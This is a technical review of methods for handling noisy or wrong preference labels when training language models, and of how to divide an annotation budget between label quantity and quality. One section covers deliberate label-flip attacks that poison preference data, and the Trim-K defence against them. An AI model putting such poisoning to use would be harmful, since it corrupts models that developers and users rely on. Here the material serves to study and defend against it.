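To check the measure, the researchers sorted the validation pairs by preference strength into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the human labels in the group with the highest strength, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data, ranked by strength. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set. Flipping the labels made those tenths about as useful as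 normal data.

The method converts strength into a soft label, $\sigma(\hat\mu)$, and trains a new reward model on it. A strength of 2 becomes 0.88, and a strength of −2 becomes 0.12, which reverses the label. The loss is lowest when the new model's score gap equals $\hat\mu$, so in effect the model learns to match the average of the ten earlier models, and the human labels affect it only through them. If all ten learned to favour long answers, the new model will learn to favour them too.

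GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting chatbots with one from ordinary RLHF, using 100 prompts per category. On harmful prompts, the soft-label version won 69 comparisons and lost 7. On helpfulness it won 24 and lost 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Flipping the weakest labels did nearly as well on harmful prompts (66 wins, 10 losses), though not on helpfulness (20 each). On MT-Bench, the soft-label version scored 6.32, flipping scored 6.22 and ordinary RLHF scored 5.82. Soft labels evidently add little over flipping here, and both methods need ten reward models first.

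### Scaling the gap instead of capping it

Conservative DPO can also use soft labels. It trains the model until the model's own preference probability equals the soft label $\hat p$. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that this produces a model that is good at evaluating text but poor at generating it.

Suppose the SFT model gives a bad response five times the probability of a good one, and 75% of people prefer the good one. Conservative DPO stops at a gap of 1.1. With $\beta = 1$, this triples the good response's relative probability, but the bad one is still more likely, by five to three. A chatbot that always gives its most likely response will keep giving the bad one, even though the model has learned people's preferences perfectly.

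The proposed alternative, geometric DPO (GDPO), multiplies the gap by a factor that depends on the soft label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,z\big)$$

A soft label of 0.95 gives a factor of 0.9, so the pair counts almost fully. A label of 0.55 gives a factor of 0.1, and a pair labeled 0.5 has no effect. Conservative DPO would push the two responses in that last pair toward equal implicit rewards. The factor has the same form as the ideal weight for an annotator's labels, $2q-1$, but it depends on the pair rather than on the annotator.

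In the noise test, a small version of Google's PaLM 2 learned to write plans for everyday goals, such as seeing a film. A larger version supplied the soft labels. The researchers flipped some of these labels at random and measured how often the larger model preferred the small model's plans to its own.

| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
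| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

Plain DPO lost less than 4 points at a flip rate of 30%. Every training pair compared a person's plan with PaLM's, so the model was trained on much the same contrast tens of thousands of times, which may have let the errors average out. GDPO scored highest throughout, but it lost 4.4 points, slightly more than plain DPO. Its advantage seems to come from using soft labels better, rather than from resisting flips.

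Conservative DPO was already 7 points behind plain DPO before anyone flipped a label, so noise can't explain its poor performance. The choice of $\beta$ might, because the researchers tried several values for plain DPO and GDPO but ran conservative DPO at plain DPO's value. In the example above, halving $\beta$ to 0.5 would multiply the good response's relative probability by nine instead of three and put it ahead.

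Conservative DPO had the best average accuracy across the test sets at predicting the larger model's choices. Plain DPO was 94.0% accurate on pairs like those in training, but its accuracy fell to 61.6% when GPT-4 had written one of the plans. A developer who wants a model to rank responses could reasonably prefer conservative DPO.

These 2024 methods used models that are small and old by current standards, and the soft labels came from other models. Later work mostly tries to estimate the chance that a label is flipped while the language model trains. RE-PO does this for each annotator, and another method does it for each pair.

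### Flip rates that depend on the item

Xu and colleagues give each pair its own flip probability, $\varepsilon_x$, and estimate it by logistic regression:

$$\varepsilon_x = \sigma(\omega \cdot h(x) + \omega_0)$$

Here $h(x)$ lists six features of the pair, and $\omega$ contains their learned weights. The features are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the model, and of their implied rewards. The loss uses the same flip formula as RE-PO, but with a flip rate for each item instead of each annotator. The table shows how strongly the loss pushes the model towards the recorded winner, where $p$ is the model's probability that this response is better.

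| Estimated flip rate $\varepsilon_x$ | Push when $p = 0.12$ | Push when $p = 0.50$ | Push when $p = 0.88$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.23 |

When a flip is as likely as not, the method ignores the label. Above that, it trains towards the opposite label.

The method, called FA-DPO, has to learn the flip rates and the preferences from the same labels. It begins with a warm-up that trains the flip model using what the language model has learned early in training. It then alternates between the two models, updating each for 20 or 50 batches at a time. In tests with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy on clean labels was 97–99% with the warm-up and 77–85% without it.

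Two theorems support the method. One shows that the language model learns the right preferences if the flip rates are accurate, and the other shows that the flip model converges quickly to the right weights if the preferences are accurate. Neither guarantees that the language model and the flip model will correct each other when both start out wrong.

The tests used UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which the chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, as judged by other language models.

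| Model and data | Added flips | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 56.4% | 66.1% | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 64.4% | 67.1% | 57.8% | 69.8% |
| Pythia 1B, HH_Golden | 0% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 77.3% | 88.7% |
| Pythia 1B, HH_Golden | 20% | 30.0% | 62.3% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
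| Pythia 1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 26.9% | 49.1% | 54.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 59.8% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 45.8% | 47.8% | 44.8% | 61.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 35.4% | 34.6% | 36.7% | 59.0% |

Robust DPO beat plain DPO in only three of the eight rows with added flips, while conservative DPO did so in six. This nearly reverses the ranking that Chowdhury and colleagues found, probably because these flips followed a pattern. Where most labels of a certain kind are wrong, robust DPO pushes even harder in the wrong direction. Some win rates are also erratic. For example, plain DPO on UltraFeedback did better with 40% flips than with 20%.

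FA-DPO achieved its large lead on flips that the researchers generated with a logistic model of the same kind that FA-DPO fits. They computed a flip probability from each pair's features and reversed every pair above a threshold, so similar pairs flipped together. To make the test harder, they gave FA-DPO only the length features. Even so, Pythia's accuracy on clean UltraFeedback labels was higher with 40% flips (70.8%) than with 10% (67.2%). Accuracy rose with more wrong labels because FA-DPO was exploiting a regularity in how the researchers made them, and real annotators' mistakes are unlikely to be so regular. With no added flips, FA-DPO's win rates were almost the same as plain DPO's.

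A more basic limit is that all six features stay the same if the two responses swap places. The flip model can therefore learn that labels on long pairs are often wrong, but not that annotators favour the longer response. It would leave length bias, one of the most common patterns in human preference data, uncorrected.

### Guarding against deliberate flips

An attacker can choose which labels to reverse, so knowing the average flip rate gives little protection. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) seek a guarantee that holds whichever labels the attacker reverses, up to a maximum of $K$.

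Their method, Trim-K, scores each pair by how much flipping its label could change a training step. The score doesn't depend on which response the label favours, so an attacker can't alter it by flipping labels. The developer removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps every pair but gives the high-scoring ones less weight. Neither version needs annotator identities or trusted labels, or tries to identify which labels are false.

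For a dataset of $N$ pairs, the training gradient then differs from that of plain DPO on the full, clean dataset by at most

$$B + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where $\delta$ is the highest score left after trimming. The second term covers flipped labels that survived. $B$ is the bias from removing good data, which the developer incurs even if nobody attacked. Under further assumptions, the bound on the gradient also limits how far the finished model can drift from the one that clean data would have produced.

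The guarantee after trimming can be weaker than the guarantee with no defence. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, $K$ is 500, the 500 highest scores average 0.16, and $\delta$ is 0.10. With no defence, 500 flips can shift the average gradient by at most $500 \times 0.16/10{,}000 = 0.008$. After trimming, the surviving flips can shift it by at most 0.0053, but the paper's general limit on $B$ adds 0.013, which brings the total to 0.018. Trimming therefore gives a better guarantee than doing nothing only if the removed pairs would have had much the same effect on training as the rest. Yang and colleagues note that their bounds do not rank the methods or predict which will work best against a particular attack.

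The proofs also apply only to models that train weights on fixed features, and they assume that training stays within a bounded region. The experiments on other models are preliminary and use small networks. In the main experiments, trimming helped most when the flipped labels were concentrated on high-scoring pairs.

The developer must also supply $K$ in advance. In principle, a guarantee against any $K$ flips also covers honest mistakes, including those caused by a length bias. But if 20% of 10,000 labels were wrong, $K$ would be 2,000, and the method would discard a fifth of the data without checking whether those labels were false. The method is better suited to a small number of malicious flips than to noise in general.

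### What a record of annotators would add

A corrected loss can be good enough when annotators are about equally accurate and their mistakes are close to random. When accuracy varies a lot, it is much less effective than knowing who gave each label. Suppose 8,000 labels come from annotators who are 95% accurate and 2,000 come from annotators who guess at random. The overall flip rate is 14%, and by the signal formula the 10,000 labels are worth 5,184 perfect ones. A developer who knows who the guessers are can drop their labels and keep a signal worth 6,480, a quarter more. Robust DPO can't do this, even with an accurate $\varepsilon$, because it assumes the same flip rate for every label.

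Systematic errors are harder to correct than random ones because a single flip rate can't describe them. Gold questions can expose a few annotators who always choose the longer response, but without a record of who labelled what, the developer can't find those annotators' other labels.

A single flip rate can also erase a minority view. If 80% of people honestly prefer A and 20% prefer B, no label is wrong. But a developer who treats the 20% as errors and trains with robust DPO at that flip rate will get a model that learns a 100% preference for A. With a record of who labelled what, the developer could at least check whether the same people keep choosing B. For this, the project only needs to give each annotator an arbitrary number, but it has to save that number when it collects the labels.

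## Dividing a fixed budget between more labels and better ones

Recording an annotator ID with each label costs almost nothing, but most other ways of improving labels use money that could buy more of them. A developer with money left can pay to label a new pair, get a second opinion on an old one, hire a more expert annotator, or recheck labels that seem doubtful.

### A second opinion or a new pair

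Suppose three annotators are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If all three label the same pair, the majority is right with probability

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 = 0.84$$

That is a clear improvement, but the developer has paid for three labels to get one. A label with accuracy $q$ is worth $(2q-1)^2$ perfect labels on close pairs, by the signal formula used earlier for cut-offs. The majority label is worth 0.47 perfect labels, while three labels on separate pairs would be worth 0.25 each, or 0.75 in total.

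Majority vote wastes some information because it treats a 3–0 result and a 2–1 result alike. In this example, a unanimous label is right 96% of the time and a split one only 75%. Weighting the pairs accordingly raises the value from 0.47 to 0.52, still well below 0.75. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) similarly finds, in theory and experiments, that training on the separate labels works better than training on the majority's choice if the model suits the data. Models learn more slowly from the majority's choice, but that method is more robust.

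The table extends the calculation to the next label a developer might buy, assuming that the existing labels are 75% accurate, that training weights each pair by its credibility, and that new pairs are free.

| Where the next label goes | Signal gained from a 75% accurate annotator | Signal gained from a 95% accurate expert |
|---|---|---|
| A new pair | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| A pair with one label | 0.15 | 0.57 |
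| A pair on which two annotators disagree | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| A pair on which two annotators agree | 0.04 | 0.22 |

A third label on a pair is worth as much as a label on a new pair if the first two disagree, because they cancel out, but it is worth almost nothing if they agree. A developer who wants majority labels should therefore ask a third person only when the first two disagree. With these annotators, that takes 2.4 labels per pair instead of 3 and gives the same majorities. *Minority Reports* (2025) finds that pruning repeat labels on two image datasets can cut annotation costs by 35% while preserving more than 99.9% of the majority labels.

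*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) compared two ways of spending a fixed budget on training data for image classifiers: labelling many images once or fewer images several times. Its method estimates each worker's accuracy by comparing the worker's labels with the classifier's predictions, much as REALM and RE-PO later did for language models. In theory, labelling each image once is best if workers are at least 82.5% accurate. That threshold comes from comparing upper limits on the error, which can be far above the actual error. In the experiments, single labels were best at much lower accuracies, including in a test where only about a fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the rest guessed among ten categories. Single labels were also best with real crowd labels for MS-COCO, a set of photographs of everyday objects.

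### Why some overlap is still worth buying

Khetan and colleagues could use single labels because their method can estimate workers' reliability even when no two of them label the same image. The Dawid–Skene method rates every worker as perfect when each image has only one label, and in the same simulation it did better with five labels on each of fewer images.

Labeling a small share of pairs more than once reduces the signal only slightly. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels from annotators who are 75% accurate, and uses 1,500 of them to label 500 pairs three times each. The signal falls by about 5%, from 2,500 to 2,380. The developer can then use the agreement rate on those 500 pairs to estimate the annotators' average accuracy to within about 3 percentage points, provided that they are about equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The developer can also read the disagreements,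 which may be honest differences of opinion.

Test sets need more labels per item than training sets. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, a real difference of 4 points between two reward models shows up as only 2 points. Using the majority of three such labels for each item raises the measured difference to 2.75 points.

### When new prompts are scarce

A new pair costs little when a developer has plenty of user prompts and a model to answer them, but much more if, for example, a doctor has to write each prompt. The last column of the table shows how expensive a new pair must be before three labels per pair are a better buy than one.

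| Accuracy of each annotator | Accuracy of the majority of three | Signal from three separate pairs | Signal from the majority label | Break-even price of a new pair, in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 75% | 84% | 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 97% | 1.92 | 0.89 | 4.1 |

Repeat labels become worthwhile at a lower cost per new pair when annotators are less accurate. With annotators who are 90% accurate, having three people label each pair makes sense only if a new pair costs more than four times as much as a label.

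New pairs should preferably come from new prompts, because ranking many responses to one prompt produces pairs cheaply, but they all concern the same request. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) tested a similar choice for a search model, using labels from a language model. With a fixed number of labels, marking one relevant passage for every query gave better rankings than marking four for a quarter of the queries.

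### What an expert label is worth

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a human comparison of two Reddit summaries cost $0.67, based on Google Cloud's price of about $0.11 per 50 words, and that GPT-4 could make the same comparison for $0.06. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that having three people label one pair cost ¥6.3, or ¥2.1 per label, while GPT-3.5 could label all nine responses to a prompt for about ¥0.32.

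Neither paper gives a separate price for experts, but the signal formula shows how much more an expert can cost than a crowd worker and still be equally good value.

| Accuracy of the crowd | Break-even price of a 90% accurate expert | Break-even price of a 95% accurate expert |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 times the crowd price | 20 times |
| 70% | 4.0 times | 5.1 times |
| 75% | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
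| 80% | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |

If a crowd label costs $0.67, a label from a 95% accurate expert is worth up to $2.17 on subjects where the crowd is 75% accurate, and up to $13.60 where it is 60% accurate. An expert who earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each pair costs $10 per label. At that price, the expert is worth hiring only where the crowd is less than about 62% accurate, so it makes sense to send experts the difficult subjects and leave the rest to the crowd.

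Experts are worth more than this if new pairs are expensive, because a wasted label also wastes the pair it was collected for. If a pair costs as much as a crowd label and the crowd is 75% accurate, the break-even price of an expert label rises from 3.2 to 5.5 times the price of a crowd label. The formula also leaves out mistakes that crowd workers share, which hiring more of them won't fix.

Developers can also improve the annotators they already have. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares three ways of having the same people check preference pairs. The table gives the average benchmark score of the resulting reward models. The starting score was 71.0.

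| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a full checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each method used a different subset of pairs, and the subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may be due to chance. The third gain is much larger. But checking facts takes time, so a developer with a fixed budget would get fewer labels this way. The annotators could consult AI models but had to make the final judgement themselves, a rule that is hard to enforce with people who would rather copy the answer.

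### Cheap labels stop helping

The signal formula is misleading for AI labels because a model's mistakes tend to follow patterns, and buying more of its labels won't remove those mistakes. Under the formula, an AI label at $0.06 needs to be only about 57% accurate to match the value per dollar of a 75% accurate human label at $0.67.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured where cheap labels stop being useful. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on yes-or-no language tasks, first with labels from a much smaller model and then with correct labels. They assumed a correct label costs $1 and a label from the smaller model $0.10, and looked for the best mix at each budget.

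| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

At $257, the best mix spends about half the money on each kind of label. The formula doesn't predict this shift towards correct labels, because it gives weak labels of a given accuracy the same value at any budget. In another of the paper's tests, the weak labels were 70% accurate, so by the formula ten of them would always be worth 1.6 correct labels. In practice, once a model has learned most of what it can from weak labels, it needs better ones. Larger models seemed to need fewer labels, so they should reach this point on smaller budgets. The prices are invented and the results come from classification tasks, so the dollar amounts don't carry over to a chatbot project.

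Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) used even cheaper labels in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*. They wrote simple rules that favoured, for example, longer responses, less varied vocabulary and more numbers, then combined the rules to label extra preference pairs. The table shows a reward model's F1 score (out of 100) for predicting held-out labels before and after they added these pairs.

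| Dataset | Original labels used | Original labels only | Best result with rule-made labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| HH | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| HH | 7,236 | 56.1 | No improvement |
| HH | 14,472 | 59.5 | No improvement |
| UltraFeedback | 2,419 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 4,828 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| MT-Bench human judgements | 989 | 71.2 | 78.2 |

The benefit generally shrank as the number of original labels grew, except on a re-scored version of UltraFeedback, where the gain was about 2 points with either 2,863 or 5,726 original labels. All the gains are somewhat inflated because each is the difference between the baseline and the best of many attempts. The MT-Bench result is also based on only 386 test pairs.

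The rules unsurprisingly didn't help much on HH, where their labels were 53% accurate. Even if the errors had been random, 100,000 such labels would have carried about as much signal as 350 perfect ones. The errors weren't random, either, since a rule that favours longer responses is wrong whenever a shorter one is better.

### Sending doubtful labels to people

*RLTHF* takes a more promising approach, in which an AI model labels everything and people correct the labels it probably got wrong. To find those labels, the method trains a reward model on the AI labels and looks for pairs where the reward model disagrees with its own training data. The steps are:

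1. Ask a general-purpose language model to label every pair in a random quarter of the dataset.
2. Train a reward model on those labels, then sort the pairs by how far it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Correct labels tend to collect at the top and mistakes at the bottom.
3. Flip the labels at the very bottom, where the reward model disagrees most strongly, and send people a batch of other low-scoring pairs.
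4. Build a new training set from the human labels, each repeated four times, and the AI labels with high scores. Leave out the doubtful middle at first and add more of it in later rounds.
5. Train a new reward model and repeat. After the last round, use the reward model to label the whole dataset.

Each round uses human labels for about 1% of the full dataset. On HH, reward-model accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the pairs. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they had labelled 7%. Relabelling 6% of the pairs can directly correct at most 6% of the labels, so much of the 14.9-point gain on HH must come from the reward model applying the corrections to similar pairs.

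The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on the relabelled datasets. The table gives its win rate against the SFT model, judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% replaced by human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

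At the prices in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, human labels for all 93,000 TL;DR pairs would cost about $62,000. RLTHF would cost about $10,000, including an AI label for every pair but excluding the extra training.

The figure of 6–7% is probably too optimistic for real annotators. The researchers simulated an annotator by taking the datasets' existing labels and flipping 25% of those in HH and 20% of those in TL;DR to match a reward model trained on the original labels. The resulting labels always match that reward model's preferences, and a new reward model can learn such consistent choices more easily than real ones. Real people would also make more mistakes on the doubtful pairs, and the method would count each mistake four times.

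Flipping the labels was reasonable, given the earlier result that DPO does better on the flipped labels. The comparison with random replacement is also fair, since both methods used the same corrected labels. The comparison supports sending doubtful pairs to people, but a developer will probably need more than 7%.

Repeating the human labels and leaving out doubtful AI labels both mattered. In a test on HH that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds with both measures, but only to 75.8% without them, about the same as with no human labels. Iterative label refinement, described earlier, also directs human effort to particular items, but it replaces weak demonstrations instead of correcting preference labels.

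### High agreement doesn't make a good training set

Paying for many opinions on each pair lets a developer keep only the pairs on which people agree. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, using a simulated two-legged robot learning to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of short videos, and the researchers trained reward models on 100 pairs chosen in three ways. In the table, 1 means the robot did as well as one trained on the task's true reward.

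| How the researchers chose the 100 pairs | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The random pairs did better than the high-agreement pairs on two tasks, and the difference on the third was within normal variation between runs. Agreement evidently has some value, because the pairs with the least agreement did worst on every task. But with 50 votes per pair, there were probably few wrong labels to remove. Even if each person were right only 60% of the time, the majority would be right more than 90% of the time. So keeping only the high-agreement pairs may mostly have reduced variety.

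Annotators also agreed more about videos from later in training, with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) rising from about 0.1 to 0.45. Yet by the end, the robots trained on human labels did worse than those trained on synthetic labels calculated from the true reward. Chatbot projects rarely have 50 votes per pair, so a filter would have more errors to remove. The experiment is therefore better evidence against filtering labels that are already accurate than against filtering in general.

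### Few good demonstrations or many

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for quality in demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, taking 750 from online forums and guides and writing most of the rest themselves. People preferred its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 automatically generated examples, and judged them at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge before fine-tuning, which mainly teaches it the style and format of a good answer.

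The comparison with 52,000 examples changed both the quality and the quantity of the data. In a more controlled test, a smaller model scored half a point higher on a six-point scale when trained on 2,000 filtered forum answers instead of 2,000 unfiltered ones. But the filter selected for length and style as well as reader votes, so the result doesn't measure the harm from false answers. More varied prompts also helped, while more examples of the same kind did not seem to.

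It isn't clear how much careful curation contributed to LIMA's results. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues picked the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets, and models trained on them beat those trained on LIMA's examples. The judges were language models, which may have favoured longer answers.

Later tests suggest that a small dataset is enough for style but not for new skills. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites research finding that style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), models that learned from a stronger model's reasoning were still improving at 500,000 examples. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained a model to fix software problems with up to 60,000 examples. The share it solved rose from 6.2% to 57.8%, levelling off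 after 48,000 examples.

A small pilot can miss such gains. In *PhysFieldBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand images of physical fields, the model scored 4.1 with 900 training examples, 45.9 with 2,250 and 47.7 with 4,500. Doubling the examples from 2,250 to 4,500 improved performance on the kinds of task in the training data but lowered it on other kinds, from 25.8 to 16.2.

Adding data helps less when its quality is mixed. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports that doubling a mixed-quality set of reasoning examples barely changed average accuracy and lowered maths accuracy by 4.9%. Adding only 0.4% more examples, all high-quality, improved both. Discarding data helps less when most of it is good. On the high-quality Tulu 3 dataset, *RAISE* (2025) found no method of selecting 1% of the examples that beat training on all of them, and the best 5% did only slightly better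 than the full set.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that structure and quality matter more than scale for reasoning data. This seems too general, because scale mattered a great deal in *NaturalThoughts* and *SWE-Master*. The survey also describes experiments in which reasoning paraphrased by a language model worked better than human-written reasoning, even when the paraphrases contained some errors. Much of the data in these later tests came from models, so they don't show how many careless human demonstrations would cancel the benefit of a larger dataset.

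*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides a much larger test for preference data. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs, mostly with AI labels, to the small starting set did not improve the reward model, but adding curated pairs kept improving it as the dataset grew. About 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of an early version of the mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

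### Conditions that favour size or quality

| Condition | Better use of the next dollar |
|---|---|
| Annotators are fairly accurate, their mistakes differ and prompts are plentiful | Single labels on new prompts |
| A new pair costs several times as much as a label | Several labels per pair |
| The crowd barely beats guessing on a subject | Experts for that subject |
| Annotators share a mistake | Better instructions, tools or reviewers |
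| Every pair already has a cheap AI label | Human checks of the doubtful ones |
| Demonstrations only need to teach style or format | A few hundred to a thousand careful examples |
| Demonstrations need to teach a new skill | Thousands of examples or more, of consistent quality |

A developer who doesn't know which condition applies can run a small test before spending the rest of the budget. The developer first trains on a quarter, a half and all of the existing labels, several times each, and scores the models on an expert-labelled test set. If the score is still rising at the full size, more labels of the same kind should help. Experts then relabel a random sample of the training data, and the developer trains one model on the new labels and another on the old labels for the same items. The developer can then compare the gain per dollar from relabelling with that from doubling the data.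 For a new skill, even the full set may be too small to show any improvement, as with the 900 examples in *PhysFieldBench*, so a flat curve at a low score is not a good reason to stop collecting.
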